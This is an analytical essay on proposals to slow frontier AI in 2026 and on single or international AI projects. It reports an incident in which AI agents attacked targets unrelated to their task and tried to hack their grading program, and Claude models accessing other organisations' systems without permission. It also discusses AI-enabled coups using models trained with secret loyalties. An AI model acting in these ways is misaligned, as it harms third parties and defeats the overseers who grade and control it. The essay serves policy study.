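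Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was OpenAI's July incident, in which a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

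His argument about 2023 is convincing for experiments on models, but less so for the other work a slowdown requires. Governments could have spent the time training inspectors, working out how to measure a lab's speed and settling the legal questions, none of which required a model that could deceive anyone. The labs also had much less to lose then. If a slowdown should wait until models are advanced enough to be worth studying, it will have to happen when there is the most money to be made.

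### Three steps and how to check them

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each lab would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, because an outsider who sees only released models can't tell how fast a lab is moving. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

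Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while a lab that invites an evaluator can presumably withdraw the invitation. Even legal authority may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. An evaluator therefore needs permission to report outside the company, and someone must have the power to act on the report.

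In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The limits are harder to check than the standards. Evaluators would need something to measure, such as how much computing power each lab gives to capability research or how soon it uses a new model to build the next one. Each lab would also need to know that its rivals were complying, without learning their methods. Evaluators could make this possible by reporting only whether each lab had kept to the limit, provided they all measured it the same way.

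Under the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which in practice mainly means China, "to the extent this is possible", as Amodei puts it. The equivalent of the first step would be to place an evaluator inside a Chinese lab, but neither government seems likely to accept that from the other. Without it, each would have to rely on signs visible from a distance, such as chip purchases and electricity use. These are better evidence of how much computing power a country has than of how it uses that power.

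### The White House accord

The six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk for xAI. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

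- The company monitors a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

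The fourth layer addresses a weakness in the *Challenger* decision, in which a concern about the seals never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. It is harder to keep such concerns from a board committee that hears directly from auditors. The rule against unintended access responds to earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

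None of the four layers limits how fast a lab may develop AI. A company could double its pace and still comply, as long as its controls worked and its auditors could keep up. The accord also created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

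The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. The text partly supports Amodei's view, because it allows for the measures to become law later. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could discuss stricter measures at those meetings if the law allows it.

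### Why competition law gets in the way

The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. If rival oil companies agree to pump less oil, prices rise, and courts condemn the agreement even if the companies meant well. An agreement among labs to delay better models looks similar, since customers would get those models later than they would under competition.

Two older antitrust cases show that a good cause may not protect an agreement between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. They had agreed to share the technology, supposedly for the public's benefit, but the government said they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing it. They settled without admitting guilt. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members refused to compete on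 price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

Antitrust law treats some kinds of restraint by AI labs much more strictly than others. A lab may decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. Rivals may generally lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all, and courts are more tolerant of common safety standards than of limits on output. But a lab that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do the same risks having the authorities treat the offer as an invitation to collude. The two labs in the earlier example need this kind of conditional promise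 when each would hold back if it trusted the other. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

A waiver would exempt a defined kind of agreement from antitrust law. An official would probably supervise the meetings to keep prices and customers off the agenda. The US government gave similar protection in 2020, when it used a provision of the Defense Production Act to shield companies that coordinated supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A promise from the current administration not to prosecute would protect the labs less, because customers and smaller rivals could still sue for three times their losses. An American waiver would not protect the labs from European competition law.

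Even a good waiver would only permit an agreement. Labs would still have to want the agreement, and when the danger is low, each could gain by breaking it. A law that limited what labs may do would bind unwilling labs too, and it would need no waiver, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The waiver's main advantage is speed, because labs that already agree could start before Congress works out the details of a law.

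### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Sacks had dismissed one of the year's proposals for limits as regulatory capture, and the companies' critics on the other side share some of that suspicion. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports their argument that a slowdown could consolidate the frontier labs' power while many others are trying to catch up. A leading company that proposes a general slowdown is also proposing to keep its lead. Karpf accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but thinks Amodei is the wrong person to decide the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

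How much a slowdown would help the leaders depends on what it limits. Suppose the best lab's model scores 100 on some capability test and a smaller company's scores 70. If nobody may go above 110, the smaller company can catch up. If everyone may improve by at most 10 points a year, it stays 30 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. The labs' recent proposals are closer to a fixed cap. Amodei wants to block models above certain capability thresholds until safety improves, and OpenAI wants a ceiling that rises as safety methods mature. Such rules would mainly hold back whoever is in front. But evaluators, audits and security cost money, and if small companies had to pay for them too, they would find it harder than Anthropic does.

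Amodei has another reply to the charge of capture. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to demand more in most areas. Companies that hope to write their own rules usually prefer a single weak national standard that overrides the states. Amodei also wants mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, which would take some of the judgment away from labs. This doesn't refute Karpf, who objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but it suggests that by late November the two men disagreed more about whether to trust Amodei's motives than about what should happen.

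Amodei also believes that a company can improve its rivals' behaviour without any agreement, through what he calls a race to the top. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become more interested in the practice (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This may work for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to work for slowing development, since a lab that slows down to impress recruits might lose others who want to work on the most advanced models.

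### The problem of China

Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China does not slow down, a six-week delay uses up 12 to 23 percent of that lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it. The plan therefore works only if China agrees to slow down or export controls on AI chips slow it down. Amodei supports trying both, but they may conflict, because a government has less reason to discuss restraint with a rival that is trying to hold it back.

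The American government has taken a small step towards cooperation with China but rejected a larger one. In September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A few days later, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two countries could use a hotline to warn each other about an escaped AI system, but it would not show them how fast the other is developing AI.

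Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing, although past arms control succeeded only between equals. The historical claim is too strong. In 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But waiting for a two-year lead has a drawback. The current lead would have to at least double, which would require American labs to speed up or chip controls to work much better, and until then nobody would be discussing a joint limit.

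Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could make a pact without trust if they agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side has reason to hold back only if it is confident that the other is also constrained, and inspection can provide that confidence. This is the stag hunt from the two-lab example, except that the confidence comes from inspection instead of trust. Under Wagman's proposal, the countries would not have to agree on a speed in advance, because the brakes would apply only once a warning sign appeared. They would still have to agree on what counts as a warning sign, and each would have to disclose its own warning signs.

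### What the labs had done by December

On November 30 Amodei and OpenAI renewed their calls for limits. OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve, and wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold of ability. Leaders at Google DeepMind and Microsoft have also called for limits, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI. Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Pacing would stop labs from training or deploying models above certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

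Anthropic had carried out its part of the September plan by starting to work with embedded evaluators. The White House accord recommends outside evaluators to all six signatories, but an auditor who visits to check controls may see much less than one who works inside the company. Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the people Anthropic moved to safety work came from the teams that make its models more capable, so the transfer should also slow capability research.

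Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's two pauses, both of which followed incidents. But Anthropic will also gain from waiting. A lab whose computing power grew at the industry's rate would have about 15 percent more after six weeks. It could then finish a three-month training run almost two weeks sooner and recover part of the delay.

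Anthropic's smallest commitment may matter more in the long run. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable ones. The table is based on the assumption that each model has to help build the next, which adds the wait to every round.

| Time needed to build the next model | Models a year without the wait | Models a year with the wait | Slowdown |
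|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 32% |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 67% |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 93% |

At close to today's pace, the rule barely slows Anthropic. If AI research became almost fully automatic, the rule would limit the company to 26 generations of models a year, however quickly each one could build its successor. This is why Amodei presents it as a first step towards a speed limit. The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because Anthropic could continue its research with older models during the wait. The rule is also experimental, according to the company, and does not bind its rivals.

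| Commitment or proposal | Whom it binds | Does it limit speed? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July 28 | Nobody | No, it requests the means to do so | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | No, but they could check a limit | Begun |
| White House accord, September 29 | Six companies, morally | No | Signed, without penalties |
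| Later start for the next Claude | Anthropic | Yes, for at least six weeks | Under way |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Slightly at today's pace | Announced as an experiment |
| OpenAI's rising ceiling | Nobody | Yes, if governments adopt it | Proposed |
| Waiver for a joint slowdown | Nobody | No, it would make a limit legal | Proposed |
| Limits agreed with China | Nobody | Yes, if the two countries agree | Rejected by Trump |

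Every limit on speed in force applied only to the company that had chosen it. The gene-splicing researchers of 1974 all stopped together and expected a decision within months, whereas AI labs would have to slow their main business without knowing for how long.

Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced many new products, including a personal assistant. By November 6 it had launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to a headline from 第一财经. In late November, The News International reported that Google was releasing Gemini models faster. A slowdown would take time to show up in releases, though, because labs had probably begun training the autumn's models before Amodei wrote his first essay. Anthropic's delay affects a model that customers have not seen, and they will notice its absence only in 2027.

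Some people think this is too little, too late. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's progress. Amodei answers that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a substantial sacrifice for one company but small compared with the year or two he thinks safety research could use.

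His own forecast also leaves little time for a law. If he was right in September, a group of agents able to seize much of the internet could exist between March and September 2027. The balance of power in Washington is due to shift in January, when the new Congress meets, and support for restrictions is growing. But for a law to prevent the disaster he describes, Congress would have to pass it within months, and an agency would then have to hire people who can test frontier models.

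## Proposals for a single AI project, and what governments have built

The White House accord, the proposed waiver and Anthropic's 14-day wait would all leave the labs as separate companies. Some people would rather merge them into a single project, one organisation that develops the most advanced AI for a country or group of countries. Its leaders could order a slowdown without persuading a rival, but they would have more power than the head of any lab has now.

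### The case for merging the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 online essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily and become something like defence contractors, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He was more confident that the project would happen than that it would go well.

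Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that a merged project could pause for longer than separate labs could without losing its lead. Suppose the best American lab is three months ahead of the next one and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If it paused alone to work on safety, the next lab would catch up in three months, but a merged American project could pause for nine months before China caught up.

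Pooling computers could lengthen the lead. If three labs with equal computing power merged, the project would immediately have three times as much as each had before. At the industry's growth rate, a lab would need about 11 months to get that much by itself. The real gain would be smaller, because labs use many of their computers to serve customers.

A merged project would also need only one set of defenses against theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers a lab sets by training it, has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national project, concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could withstand Chinese intelligence without government help, including strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff.

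He also objects to letting a chief executive control what may become the world's most powerful weapon. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the labs' special arrangements failed their first test.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders before anyone else's. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. But the recommendation attached no safety conditions, and companies with such contracts could go on competing with each other,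 so the program would have funded faster development without securing the main safety benefit of a merger.

Money is a weaker reason for a government project than it was in 1942. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the bomb project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, or about $100 billion at today's scale. Private investors put nearly three times that amount into American AI in 2025. The main things a government could add are authority and security.

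### What a merger would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the case for merging projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. They found that several of the supposed advantages could disappear or reverse.

**Domestic racing.** A merger would reduce racing between American labs, and in most formal models, fewer rivals means less danger. But teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain the labs without a merger. Rivalry also has some safety benefits, because labs look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. Hadshar and Davidson thought in 2024 that governments could feasibly regulate the worst of the racing. Two years later, the only limits on speed are those the labs have set themselves,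 so keeping the labs separate looks worse than they expected.

**Racing with China.** A bigger lead would give the United States more time to pause later, so going faster at first could make the race safer. But it isn't clear that merging American labs would produce a bigger lead. A government project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might merge its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Even with a comfortable lead, politicians who had founded a project to beat China would find it hard to defend a pause. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued long after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb.

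A merger could also raise research risk. One reader of the essay compared a merger to nuclear fusion research, where supporters of one reactor design won most of the public money for decades and other designs got little. Another replied that fusion was hard and needed better materials. Merging labs that already use the same basic method would reduce variety less than fusion's funding did, but it would leave fewer people free to disagree with the leadership.

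**Security.** Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would be harder to steal from, but say it would also be a more tempting target and spies might start earlier. They think the government could protect several labs by providing strong security or requiring it. A reader objected that several labs are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose each of three labs has an independent 10 percent chance a year of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one theft occurs is 27 percent, so merging the labs would make theft less likely unless the merged project faced nearly three times the risk of a single lab. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of merging, since the stolen weights might not be those of the best model.

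Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to keep model weights from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has more skill and a stronger motive to steal them. Another reader pointed out that security should be compared at the same level of AI capability, not on the same date. If merging speeds up the work, the project will have less time to build its defences before its models become dangerous.

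Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger mainly because of concentration of power. They call centralising "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain, and think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, which they put below 10 percent. Suppose a merger reduces that chance by a fifth but adds four percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control was 10 percent, the merger lowers it by only two points, so it does more harm than good. If the chance was 50 percent, the merger lowers it by ten points, which outweighs the added risk of dictatorship. People who are much more worried about losing control could therefore accept all of their other arguments and still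 want one project.

### How one controller could escape everyone else's checks

Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs a lot of help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to oust Mikhail Gorbachev, but the coup failed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. OpenAI's employees had a similar power over their directors in 2023, because the company was worth little without its staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could do the work of the people who might refuse.

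Researchers would probably lose their influence first. Once AI does most of the research, a project's leader no longer needs staff who might resign or alert the press. The leader could then train the models to obey one person. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same work, adds that this loyalty could be secret and hard to detect. If the models also build and test their successors, they might pass the loyalty on when few people are left to notice it.

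The leader could also give everyone else an older model and use the best one for help with strategy, hacking, weapons and persuasion. A coup would still need force, but if the army and the civil service came to depend on the project's models, orders would no longer have to pass through soldiers and officials who could refuse them.

Aschenbrenner warns that the head of a private lab could overthrow the government without the employees' cooperation, because AI would be doing most of their jobs. The same would be true of a president in control of the project, because generals can check a president by refusing illegal orders only while the army needs generals. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command.

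Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) extends the danger beyond one country. If AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, whoever controls the project might be able to disarm every other state and stop anyone else from catching up. Other governments would then have only as much power as the project's controllers chose to give back. This would require very fast, sustained progress that stays inside one organisation, and nobody knows how likely that is. A private company is less likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first.

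Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would be hard if there were only one AI project, since every supplier would probably depend on the same underlying models.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a narrower project as a compromise. It would carry out only the initial training and the safety tests, and at least several companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing plan to make a very powerful project follow its rules. Competing labs sell access to their models because they need the money, while a monopoly would do so only because a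 rule required it.

### Would rivals sabotage a crash project?

Even a project that its own country could control might frighten others into attacking it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened power could corrupt the rival's training run, or hack or bomb its data centre. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it could deter both sides from seeking dominance.

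Suppose China regards American domination as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 200. It believes an American project has a 50 percent chance of leading to domination, and that a cyberattack would halve this chance but carry a 10 percent risk of war. Attacking reduces China's expected loss from domination by 25 and adds an expected loss of 20 from war, so China attacks. If it had put the chance of domination at 30 percent, the reduction would have been only 15, and China would have held back. A government that announces a race to superintelligence raises its rival's estimate of the chance of domination, whether or not the technology would make domination possible.

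*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would be technically very hard to achieve, because the attacker would have to prevent almost all retaliation. But foreign governments might still fear for their countries' survival and be tempted to act first.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. An attack might also achieve little if the target had hidden its computers or could rebuild them. The threat of an attack may not be believable either, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

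AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a country watching its rival's chips and data centres might misjudge what the rival is doing. It might miss a better algorithm, much as the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing than they expected. It might also mistake a large cloud computing service for a superintelligence project and attack it.

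Hendrycks answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, written with Adam Khoja in September 2025. They still expect states to threaten sabotage if a rival's project seems to endanger their survival. Another defender of the idea, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, proposed thousands of AIs doing AI research without people as a clearer red line. Such research would probably take months to produce a decisive lead, leaving rivals time to notice and respond. The line has since become harder to see because people and AI now share much of the work.

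The critics make a good case against relying on sabotage to keep the peace, but they don't show that a crash project would be safe from sabotage. Unclear red lines and poor information could lead a frightened government to attack too early as easily as too late.

Security and deterrence also conflict. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff of this kind needs projects secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to see and sabotage them. The single project Aschenbrenner wants, at a guarded desert site, would be designed to keep those states out. If it succeeded, they would know less about its progress.

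A crash project meant to win a race to superintelligence might instead start one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. They want the United States to put safety first, both on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a contest that it could lose or that could end in war or a loss of control over AI.

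### Three international designs

Several countries could share a project so that no single government controlled it. The proposals differ mainly in whether companies could keep competing with it.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote and publishes its results. People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually want governments to pay jointly for computers and researchers, sometimes only for safety research, while companies carry on as before. This could reduce the research risk of safety work that no company wants to fund, but it would not slow the labs. If the project trained frontier models itself, it would add another competitor. Publishing everything would also make dangerous models public.

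In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that a Multinational AGI Consortium develop advanced AI and share the benefits among its members. Governments would ban everyone else in the world from developing it, but companies could still build AI for narrow tasks. This design would do the most to end racing, but nearly every country with enough chips would have to accept the ban, and the three did not try to work out how to achieve that.

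Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is far more detailed. Its proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the chip industry (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). China could join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and countries that broke its rules would lose all trade in AI.

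| | CERN for AI | Multinational AGI Consortium | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Each member state, equally, if it copies CERN | Member governments, with the details left open | Member countries, by their share of the investment |
| Who owns the models | The laboratory, which would normally publish its work | The consortium | The project |
| What remains private | All of today's AI industry | AI for narrow tasks | Contracts to build the models, shares without votes, products and smaller models |

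The United States would hold 52 percent of Intelsat for AGI, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that followed the rules. New members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would get no votes. The United States could settle most questions alone, but major decisions, such as what values to give a model or when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

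The need for consent from five other founders could be all that stops the United States from making every major decision alone. Suppose the 10 percent for rule-abiding countries carried no votes, since many of those countries would not be members, and companies bought 12 of the 23 percent on sale. The United States would then have 52 of the 78 percentage points that could vote, exactly the two thirds needed for a major decision. Yet the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two thirds of the votes and omits the founders' consent.

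The proposal also has physical safeguards. Each founder would hold part of an encrypted copy of the weights, and nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. These checks would work without a court, which matters if one member might become too powerful for any court to restrain. But the project must unlock a model to use it, so the American government could still try to seize a running data centre before its partners reacted. The proposal's author doubts that Washington would accept the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

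To get well ahead of everyone else, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. AGI would then arrive sooner, which the author would accept in return for more control, including the ability to stop and start development. This is a gamble because the danger would certainly come earlier, but the members would still have to decide later whether to make the pause that is supposed to justify it.

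Intelsat, the international satellite network, shows that the United States will sometimes share control of an important technology. The United States started with 61 percent of the votes, but the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped every member at 40 percent. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables then eroded Intelsat's advantage, and it became a private company in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts this history and proposes a similar body for AI, which would also renegotiate its terms, within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045 at the latest. But AGI, unlike a satellite network, could make one member far stronger than the rest, and that member would then have little reason to give up votes.

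The author has since become less sure that the plan is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial pressure might be enough to make AI do what people intend. Forethought doesn't plan to continue this work, according to its *International AGI Project Series* (2026).

### What governments have built

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is meant to speed up science using AI, not to build AGI. The order required the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and to choose at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department then signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

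The mission therefore directs some research as well as supplying computers and data. It has security rules for its own systems, but it doesn't limit how capable the companies' models may become or how fast the companies may improve them. Its aims are closer to the broad, Apollo-like civilian programme that Chessen and Martell recommended than to a secret race for one decisive weapon. Chessen and Martell also wanted the government to pay for alternatives to today's dominant AI methods and for much more safety research.

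China has set national goals for AI since 2017, when the government published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. In August 2025 it added "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI agents and similar tools through industry, public services and daily life, with targets for 2027 and 2030. These plans influence what officials, banks and state funds support, so they direct research and investment more than the Genesis Mission does. But companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still compete, and China has no known equivalent of Aschenbrenner's project. AI Frontiers notes that China's leading AI firms have close ties to the state and must assist it on request, so the government could probably create such a project quickly.

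China also sets limits, though mostly on what AI may say. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A model can pass this kind of check and still be dangerous in other ways, and the rules don't limit how capable it can be.

The European Union is building the clearest example of a programme that supplies resources. Its AI gigafactories are large computing centres that governments and companies would finance together, each planned to hold around 100,000 advanced chips. The European Commission first proposed up to five and compared the scheme to a CERN for AI. In November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe planned seven, for about €30 billion. Researchers and companies would use them for their own projects, and nobody would direct a common research programme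 the way CERN's directors do. Safety duties come from a separate law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It applies both to an American lab that sells its models in Europe and to a start-up that trains one in a gigafactory.
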